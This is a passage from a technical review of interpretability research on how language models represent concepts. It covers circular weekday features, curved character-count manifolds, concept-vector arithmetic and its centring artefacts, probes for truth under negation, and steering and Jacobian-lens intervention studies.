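Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension, which also challenges the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles. GPT-2 does the same with the years of the twentieth century.

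To exclude pairs of ordinary features, "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, and two breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other, so when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The paper searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. The search found few other multidimensional features that the researchers could interpret, and they were unsure whether such features are rare or the search missed them.

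Numbering the days from 0 to 6, we can write an ideal circle as

h(k) = cos(2πk/7) · a + sin(2πk/7) · b

where a and b are two perpendicular directions of equal length. Linear probes read some facts from this circle perfectly. The probe that points towards Tuesday gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less than 0 for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. The number k is another matter. The best linear probe for it explains only 66% of the variance, because a weighted sum cannot keep rising all the way round a circle and then drop from 6 to 0.

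Whether the circle counts as linear depends on the definition. Engels and colleagues call it linear because it lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, but also non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. The circle can also count as linear under Olah's condition of addition and scaling in Anthropic's 2024 update, with each point on it defining a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along the ray for Tuesday represents Tuesday more strongly, and moving around the circle changes the day. A probe for a single day finds one of these rays, so a successful probe doesn't rule out a feature with several dimensions.

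Olah suggested that calling the days of the week one multidimensional feature would be more natural if the model also used the points between them, for example by placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral 7B does this. It placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate positions instead of a continuous ring. Clock times shifted the days in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Uncertainty between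 two days didn't fill the gaps either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's ray and moved inwards as the two days became equally likely.

In natural text, the activations for each weekday were at first much more scattered, because the preceding words also shifted them. To separate this effect, Gupta and colleagues took excerpts that end in a weekday, substituted each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, because context mostly shifts all seven days together.

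These findings make the circle a weaker counterexample. Seven rays of adjustable strength closely resemble seven ordinary features with overlapping directions, and the inward movement under uncertainty is what Olah's scaling condition would predict. But the days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix. The simplest helix has one coordinate that grows with the number n and two that trace a circle, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). The circular coordinates give the position of n in a cycle of length T, so with T = 10 they would give its last digit. A linear probe can read n from the first coordinate, but a successful probe for n would not reveal the circular part of the representation.

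### A good probe on a curved representation

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the current line. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985.

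Character count meets the usual standard for a linear feature because a linear probe can read it, yet its representation is curved. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A probe can recover the count from one component of the position on this curve, just as height tells you how far you have climbed on a spiral staircase, but it doesn't capture how the curve twists.

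The winding appears to be a useful compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts such as 42 and 43 would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts, which would be wasteful. The curve also suits attention, which compares vectors by their dot product. If the count a and the line width b lay on straight lines, their dot product would be proportional to a · b, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match. On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between the two points and is largest when they coincide. Some of the model's attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product peaks when the line has a certain number of characters left.

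Gurnee and colleagues also trained a set of 150 probes, one for each character count. Their root mean square error was about five characters. Each probe responded most strongly to its own count, less to the counts on either side, and then somewhat more again to counts further away. They attribute this rebound to squeezing many nearly distinct positions into a few dimensions, a form of the interference described in the previous section. Their early attempts at probing made little progress, and they now think this was because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

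### Storage by magnitude

Each representation described so far lies in its own subspace, even if it curves within it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception in recurrent networks trained to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored all the symbols in the same dimensions, with magnitudes that depended on each symbol's position in the sequence.

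The decimal number 352 works in a similar way. It stores three digits in a single coordinate, each at its own order of magnitude. No linear function of that coordinate gives the middle digit. One has to subtract the 300 first and then look at what remains. These are called "onion" representations because they have to be peeled one layer at a time.

For each network, they trained three methods of replacing a symbol in the stored sequence, each based on a different assumption about how the network stores sequences. They then checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence correctly.

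| Width of the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A separate magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

This is the clearest counterexample to the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general. It is less certain how far it applies to language models, because these networks are tiny, have a different architecture and perform one artificial task. The networks with enough capacity also developed linear subspaces, although the magnitude method worked on them too.

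### Tying each claim to a model, layer, feature and dataset

In the Othello case, changing the labels or the selection of positions changed whether a concept was linear. For truth, the layer decided whether a probe survived negation. Lee and colleagues build this dependence into their definition. A feature f is linearly represented in model M, at layer l, over dataset D, if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

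average over texts x in D of loss(W · h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation at that layer, f(x) is the correct label, the loss measures the error, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. Even a familiar concept name can refer to different features. One study treats gender as the change from "king" to "queen", while another treats it as bias in sentences about nurses, so a result for one gives little information about the other.

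The definition makes claims testable, but it leaves two important choices to the researcher, the error tolerance and the baseline. Black versus white in Othello-GPT would count as linear with a tolerance of 30% errors but not with 5%. The formula includes no baseline, so a concept that a simple word count can predict would pass as easily as one that the model has to compute. Reporting Garg's floor alongside the four other specifications would fix this.

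Lee and colleagues call the condition above representation formation, and separate it from representation use, which requires that changing the feature in the activation changes the output accordingly. Probing can establish only formation. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, for example, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as guessing would give. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board became readable with the layer at which the correct legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. In those cases the model must have had some way of finding legal moves without the complete board, though interventions showed that its board representation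 still affected its output.

### Middle layers and the last layer

The theorems about linear concepts cover only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that probes usually work best in the middle layers. Sentiment is easiest to read there and gets harder to read towards the end. Probe scores for place and time level off about halfway through the network, and political perspective is also clearest in the middle. In a 2025 study of six concepts, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues add that non-linear representations have been found most often in the last layer, although the curve for character counts, which appears within the first two layers, is an exception. They know of explanations for why middle layers give better representations in general, but not for why those representations should be more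 linear.

The mismatch does not contradict the theorems, partly because they concern a different kind of concept. Park and colleagues' theory deals with contrasts between possible next words, such as "king" and "queen", while most probing studies deal with properties of the text so far. After "The film was a complete waste of", the last layer has to make "time" a likely next word. The review's negative sentiment matters there only as far as it affects that word, so this information could fade once the model has used it. This explanation is plausible but untested.

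By Lee and colleagues' standard, comparing the theorems with these experiments changes both the feature and the layer. A better test would take a contrast that the theory covers, such as French versus Spanish, and measure how well it can be read linearly at every layer, using the same texts and the same floor. If this contrast was also easiest to read in the middle layers, the difference in concepts could not explain the mismatch.

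## Tests of adding, subtracting and cancelling concept vectors

Vector arithmetic works only if the change from one concept to another, such as from male to female, is nearly the same vector in every context. This is a stronger condition than a probe requires. Tests of vector arithmetic are easy to misread because some sums cancel regardless of what the model has learned.

### Cancellation that the arithmetic guarantees

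*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses a difference of means to get a vector from arguments that the model judges invalid to those it judges valid. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign, because a − b = −(b − a). That the "invalidity vector" is the exact opposite of the "validity vector" is therefore not a discovery about the model. Chains of differences behave the same way. With three class averages μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃,

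(μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₂) = μ₃ − μ₁

holds exactly in any model, trained or not.

The same equation is a real test when the three vectors are fitted separately. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, trained linear classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart inside a small image network. He then added the vector from digit 1 to digit 2 to the vector from 2 to 3, and checked whether the sum was closer to the vector from 1 to 3 than to any other vector starting at 1. In most cases it was, and this happened more often with vectors fitted to the boundary between two digits than with ordinary classifier weights.

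Taking a difference also removes any offset that both classes share, and researchers use this deliberately. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compares pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", so that the topic and the sentence pattern cancel. However, only components that are equal in both activations cancel. Vicidomini reads the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so before the first layer the difference is zero and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", so the difference includes the identity of the two words, and the average AUROC over six models was 0.534 before the first layer.

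Centring has a less obvious effect. Suppose we have k concept vectors and subtract their common mean from each. The centred vectors w(1), …, w(k) sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplied out, this gives

0 = sum of all |w(i)|² + sum of w(i) · w(j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

If every vector has length r and every pair has cosine c, the right-hand side is k·r² + k(k − 1)·r²·c, and therefore

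c = −1/(k − 1)

The cosine is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. When lengths and angles vary, the average dot product over all pairs of k vectors is still −1/(k − 1) times the average squared length, so some pairs must have negative dot products.

For instance, suppose jazz, tax law and volcanoes have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their mean turns the first two into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which have a cosine of −0.5, although jazz is not the opposite of tax law. So a negative cosine between centred vectors is not in itself evidence that their meanings are opposed. A cosine well below −1/(k − 1) is more informative, because centring alone doesn't explain it.

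### The component that concept vectors share

Without centring, cosines are usually biased the other way, making unrelated concepts look alike. Suppose each concept vector is m + r(i), where all concepts share m and r(i) is specific to concept i. If m is three times as long as each r(i) and perpendicular to them all, two concepts with perpendicular r(i) have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, and two with opposite r(i) have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If m is ten times as long, the cosines are 0.99 and 0.98, so unrelated and opposite pairs have almost the same cosine.

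One source of m is the average activation. Every class average includes whatever the texts have in common, such as the prompt format, and anything the network adds to every activation regardless of the input. Subtracting one class average from another removes this shared part, which a single class average still contains.

Differences can acquire a shared component too, if they all use the same baseline. Suppose a researcher computes ten trait vectors by subtracting the average for neutral texts from the average for each trait. Any peculiarity of the neutral texts then enters all ten with the same sign. Let a(0) be the neutral average and a(i) the average for trait i, both measured from the mean of all texts, and suppose these vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Then

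(a(i) − a(0)) · (a(j) − a(0)) = |a(0)|²

and each difference has a squared length of 2|a(0)|², so the cosine between any two trait vectors is 0.5, even though the traits are unrelated.

The shared component m matters even more when concept vectors are added, because the shared parts all add up while the particular parts r(i) partly cancel, as random interference does. If m and the r(i) are equally long and all perpendicular to each other, one concept vector has a cosine of 0.71 with m, but the sum of ten has a cosine of 0.95 with it, so the sum mostly represents what the ten concepts have in common.

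Centring removes m, but it makes each vector depend on the rest of the set. "Joy" centred on the mean of several emotions describes how joyful texts differ from other emotional texts, while centring it on the mean of all topics also includes whatever distinguishes emotional writing from the rest. Adding or dropping a concept changes the mean and therefore every cosine, so a centred cosine means little without the list of concepts averaged.

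In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) found that raw cosines can reveal little about how two words are related. They ran 1,000 word pairs for each of several WordNet relations through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The average cosines in the middle layers were nearly identical for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. But when a linear probe was applied to sentences containing both words to choose among five relations, it identified antonyms with up to 98% accuracy in Llama and 68% in Pythia. A large shared component would produce this pattern, because it would dominate every cosine but the probe's output needn't depend on it.

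### Word offsets

Analogy tests measure how often sums such as king − man + woman give the right word. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on older analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016, so the score depends on which relations the test includes. A correct answer shows only that the right word was closer in angle to the sum than any other candidate, not that the two offsets (here king − man and queen − woman) are equal.

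The kind of relation seems to matter in later models too. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations such as company and CEO. The 26 word-pair concepts that Park and colleagues confirmed in LLaMA-2 are consistent with this, since most were common grammatical changes. Their test was also easier than an analogy question, because each left-out pair only had to extend along the shared direction, not end at the right word.

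### Adding several attributes

An analogy changes one attribute at a time. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether several attributes add up. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as a request for an adventure movie at a particular theatre. Each sentence carried three or four labels out of 47, such as location, theatre name and genre. The test had four steps:

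1. Average the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of labels. There were 90 combinations.
2. Leave one combination out, and find one vector per label such that the sums of these vectors fit the other averages as closely as possible.
3. Predict the left-out average by adding the vectors of its labels, and compare the prediction with the real one.
4. Repeat everything 100 times with the labels shuffled among the combinations.

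Hits@5 in the table is how often the real average was among the five nearest to the prediction. Random guessing among 90 candidates would give about 6%. The first two models are built to produce sentence vectors. The third is Llama-2 7B, whose activations Guo and colleagues averaged over all tokens.

| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled | Hits@5, real labels | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
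| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Attributes add well enough to pick out an unseen combination about half the time. The cosine for Llama is 0.94, but shuffled labels reach 0.82, so the high cosine does not by itself show near-perfect addition. Shuffled labels score so well because of the shared component. Every sentence has three or four labels, so if each label vector contains about a third of that component, their sum predicts most of any average.

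An extreme case is an untrained BERT, an older transformer, whose predictions had a cosine of 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that its vectors do not capture conceptual relationships and that additivity emerges through training. But the untrained network's Hits@5 was already 44%, compared with 48% after two million training steps. This is probably because sentences with the same labels share words, and even a random network preserves some of that information. Part of the additivity in this test may therefore come from the sentences rather than from what the model learned.

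The shared component also makes layers harder to compare. In SBERT, the cosine with real labels fell from 0.94 in the second-to-last layer to 0.78 in the last, which Guo and colleagues describe as a drop in compositionality. But the cosine with shuffled labels fell much further, from 0.83 to 0.49, and Hits@5 barely changed, from 62% to 59%. A smaller shared component in the last layer would explain all three changes, even if additivity stayed the same.

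Because the test uses averages over many sentences, it gives little evidence of how accurately attributes add in a single sentence. The fit was looser for individual words. Guo and colleagues split 278 words into a root and suffixes, as in weight + y + ly for "weightily", and predicted each word2vec vector from its parts. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.44, which was higher than for every shuffled version, but the reconstruction was far from close.

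### Opposites

The idea that opposites lie on one line with opposite signs is difficult to test, because any two points lie on a line and have opposite signs when measured from their midpoint. The test needs a zero point that doesn't depend on those two points, for example one taken from neutral texts or a third class. Comparing raw vectors doesn't help either, because "happy" and "sad" appear in similar contexts, and models that learn from context tend to give such words similar vectors.

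No constant offset can turn words into their antonyms. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing, so 2v = 0 and v = 0. A vector for antonymy must therefore work differently from the one that turns male words into female ones. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found a vector that seems to represent the task of giving an opposite. They summed the outputs of three attention heads in Llama 3.1 while it completed lists of antonyms. The resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between English and French prompts, and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. When a prompt mixed antonyms with translations, adding the vector made the model more likely to answer with an antonym. They also looked for vectors for the opposites "previous" and "next", but found no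 stable vector for either, so the two could not be compared.

The word "not" doesn't simply reverse a vector either. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared activations for "Y" and "not Y" and found that one direction roughly separates them in early layers, whatever Y is. If "not" reversed the part r that is particular to each word, the step from "Y" to "not Y" would be −2r, which differs in direction from word to word, so there would be no common direction. The models mainly constructed a new representation for the negated concept, though they also weakened the representation of Y as they moved it to the end of the sentence.

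The truth of negated statements is the best-studied case. Vicidomini computed one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, each as a difference of means. The cosine between the two directions would be 1 if the activations represented only truth, and −1 if they represented only whether the two halves of a statement match. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

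We can split these directions into a part G that stays the same under negation and a part P that reverses:

t(affirmative) = G + P

t(negated) = G − P

If the two directions are equally long, G and P are perpendicular, and the cosine is (|G|² − |P|²)/(|G|² + |P|²). A value of −0.415 means that P is about 1.6 times as long as G. Although G is the smaller part, the normalized sum of the two directions, which points along G, still classified negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954. Bürger and colleagues had reported such a two-dimensional structure in 2024. Vicidomini's result covers one small model, and the balance between G and P probably varies between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested probes trained on affirmative statements on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B,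 four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the 8B model they generalized more readily to statements joined by "and" or "or" than to negated ones.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no basis for labelling these true or false. For 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the study trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. It then measured the effective rank of the two probes' directions, which is 1 for vectors on one line and 2 for vectors at right angles. The effective rank was 1.73 with one kind of probe and 1.93 with a more accurate kind, and the study concludes that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

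The centring identity suggests a more modest conclusion. With differences of means, "true against the rest" is μ(true) minus the average of the other two class means, which is 1.5 times the centred vector for "true". If the three classes are equally distinct, the cosine is −0.5, and two vectors with that cosine have an effective rank of 1.93 by a common definition. The study's probes are not differences of means, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the true and false directions could have been exact opposites only if the invented statements lay on the line through the true and false ones. The result shows that "unknown" is not a halfway point between true and false, but true and false statements could still be opposites when compared only with each other.

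Few studies seem to test directly whether opposite traits, such as cheerful and gloomy, have opposite vectors. Most compute a single vector as the difference between the two traits, so the vector for one is the reverse of the other by construction. This doesn't establish whether steering with the reversed vector produces the opposite behaviour. Some indirect evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which usually allow each direction only a positive strength. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this restriction splits concepts such as male and female into two directions when one direction with positive and negative strengths would be enough, and proposes an autoencoder that allows both. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that ordinary autoencoders learn pairs of frequently active features that point in opposite directions, and that these pairs disappear when negative strengths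 are allowed. Its theory predicts such a pair only for a variable that is active more than half the time.

This suggests that some variables in language models run along a line through zero. A pair of opposite directions does not prove this, because the toy model of superposition also placed rare, unrelated features opposite each other to save space. How often a feature is active can help distinguish the two cases. Signed features do not always improve autoencoders, however. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder with signed features reconstructed the activations of Pythia-160M less accurately than an ordinary one did.

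### Intersections and unions of concepts

Adding vectors is a poor way to express "and". Suppose an eagle has readings of 1 for "flies" and 1 for "hunts", while a dove has 3 and −1. Both total 2, although the dove doesn't hunt. Identifying animals that both fly and hunt requires a separate condition for each attribute.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, presented at the conference ICLR, builds such conditions from concept directions. Each attribute m has a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m), and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d(m) ≥ τ(m). All the points that satisfy this form a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. A concept with a set Y of attributes is the region where all its half-spaces overlap. If some vector c satisfies c · d(m) = τ(m) for every attribute, subtracting c from all the objects moves every threshold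 to zero. Such a c always exists when the directions are linearly independent, and the region is then

R(Y) = all v with v · d(m) ≥ 0 for every m in Y

The meet of two concepts is the region that satisfies all the attributes of both. For "can fly" and "can hunt", it contains the birds of prey. The join is the most specific concept that covers both, such as "canine" for dogs and wolves. The union of two such regions is not generally a region of the same kind, so Xiong approximates the join.

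Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a meet and a join. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes generates a lattice, even if the entries are random, so experiments are needed to test whether the lattice from a model's activations matches one that people would recognize.

To find out, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognition terms from WordNet and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label every object. The vector for each object was the last layer's activation, averaged over the tokens and synonyms of its name. From these vectors Xiong fitted a direction for each attribute and predicted which objects have it. A second test predicted which concepts include which others. It scored how well concept A satisfies the attributes on which concept B is strong:

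inclusion of A in B = sum of φ(B's reading on m) · σ(A's reading on m) / sum of φ(B's reading on m)

σ maps a reading to a value between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to attributes on which B has a high reading. The table shows F1 scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. The baseline uses class averages instead of fitted directions.

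| Domain | Attributes, fitted | Attributes, baseline | Inclusion, fitted | Inclusion, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes. The fitted directions clearly capture something, but the recovered hierarchy has many errors, and the attribute labels come from another language model.

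The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain, and the method ranked the correct WordNet answer higher than both baselines did. But the scoring rule gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' readings on each attribute, and the join the larger, which doesn't match the definition by regions. By that definition, a meet has every attribute of either concept, so a high reading in one concept should stay high in the meet. The examples are also puzzling, because the top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", none of which is a kind of zebra. They look more like near neighbours of "horse" than an intersection.

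### Hierarchies inside the network

Xiong's experiments use only the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* examines earlier layers in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its data cover locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms, limited to facts that the models already know. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, the study approximates the model's own computation by a linear map from child to parent:

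parent ≈ W · child + b

The matrix W is the average rate at which the parent's activation changes with the child's. Running the map backwards from the activations for "Japan" gives a concept vector for "part of Japan", which one can compare with the activation for "Osaka". For locations, the study fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has a larger dot product with the correct parent's vector than with any other parent's. The swap test subtracts the old parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and adds a new parent's. For Paris, for example, it subtracts "part of France" and adds "part of Germany". The test succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. Llama 3.1 8B had the following results, averaged over levels.

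| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, class average | Swap, linear map | Swap, class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| Persons | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organizations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

The class average is the mean of the children's activations, so it includes the shared component, which may partly explain its poor accuracy. In a swap, most of that component cancels because one average is subtracted from another. The linear map's advantage in swaps is therefore better evidence than its advantage in accuracy that it finds directions the model uses. Even so, the swaps often fail. One turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but another didn't turn LeBron James into a tennis player. On a set of examples common to all four models, Qwen3 14B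 had swap rates of only 12% to 55%.

The maps scored best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. These dimensions depended on the domain. A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but swaps based on it mostly failed. Subspaces from different domains also overlapped less than those from the same domain. A single "is a kind of" vector therefore seems unlikely to work for both cities and athletes.

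Concept vectors were nonetheless arranged similarly in each domain's subspace. They clustered by branch, such as Asia and Africa, and were often ordered by level within a branch. The study compared the shapes of these sets of vectors using a measure that does not require matching individual concepts. Distances between two hierarchical domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the concept vectors had been transformed by a fitted map and averaged, while the nouns' activations had not.

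## Intervention studies of which directions change the output

Probing alone can't show whether a model uses the information in its activations, so researchers also intervene on them. They add a vector (steering), remove an activation's component along a direction, or exchange one concept's component for another's. The exchange is similar to the swap in the previous section that turned a baseball player into a soccer player.

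### Why a direction that reads a concept may not write it

Let s be an output score, such as the score of "queen", and let g be its gradient, the list of rates at which s changes with each coordinate of the activation. Adding α times a vector v changes the score by about

α (g · v) + ½ α² (v · Hv)

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes. When α is small, only the first term matters, so steering measures how far v extends along g. A probe measures how well a direction separates texts, which can be quite different.

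Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both +1 for female texts and −1 for male ones, but the later layers use only the second. The probe (1, 0) then classifies gender perfectly, yet adding (1, 0) to the activation has no effect on the output. Now suppose a third coordinate is always zero in real text, but a nonzero value would affect the later layers. Steering along it changes the output, although no probe could extract any information from it. Successful steering may therefore rely on activations that no text would produce.

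Yao and colleagues showed that a probe's weights and the displacement that changes a concept are different kinds of object, even when the model uses the concept. In experiments, Li and colleagues steered more successfully with a difference of means than with the weights of their best probe, as Gangloff (2026) recounts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, differences of means were the best detectors of concepts but steered less well than prompting or further training.

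Adding and subtracting a vector have equal and opposite effects only when α is small, because changing the sign of α reverses the formula's first term but not its second.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that its reliability depends heavily on the behaviour, and that on some prompts it has the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated the causes by steering Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't.

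Two geometric properties predicted reliable steering. The first was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction. To see why this matters, suppose there are n differences of length one, with an average pairwise cosine of c. Their mean has length

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

which is close to √c when n is large. This is also the average cosine between one difference and the mean. If c is 0.04, a typical difference has a cosine of only 0.2 with the steering vector, so the vector describes no single example well. One can always compute an average, even if the examples have almost no direction in common.

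The second predictor was how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector, measured by the gap between their averages relative to the spread within each kind. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Noisy or badly matched examples would also lower both measures.

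The same experiments compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. For a given behaviour, these produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. This is consistent with the formula above, in which only the component along the gradient matters. For example, the vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04, yet both raise a score with gradient (1, 0, 0) by the same amount. A steering vector that works may therefore not be the only direction for its behaviour, or even the main one.

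### The Jacobian lens

Another approach starts from the output and works backwards to find the directions that affect it. The oldest tool of this kind, the logit lens, applies the unembedding vectors directly to the activations of an earlier layer. This assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, has three steps for each layer:

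1. Take a text, a token position in it, and the same or a later position. Compute the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of the final activation at the later position changes with each coordinate of the layer's activation at the earlier one.
2. Average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is a single matrix J.
3. For each token y in the vocabulary, compute the vector v(y) = Jᵀu(y), where u(y) is the token's unembedding vector.

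A small change δ in the activation changes the final activation by about Jδ, so it changes the score of y by about u(y) · Jδ = v(y) · δ. For a change of given length, the score rises most if δ points along v(y). Suppose a toy model's later layers swap its two coordinates, and "queen" has the unembedding vector (0, 2). The logit lens would read "queen" from the second coordinate of the earlier layer, but v("queen") is (2, 0), which lies along the first.

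The averaging removes effects that depend on context. If a direction makes "queen" more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero. The average keeps only a direction's general tendency to make the model produce the word, now or later.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors v(y) can span the whole residual stream, making every activation a combination of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define a smaller set, the J-space, which contains only sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors were typically active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

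### A small set of directions with a special function

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

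Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also swapped the vectors of the answers, to check whether the "spider" vector simply contains some of the answer "8". Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer.

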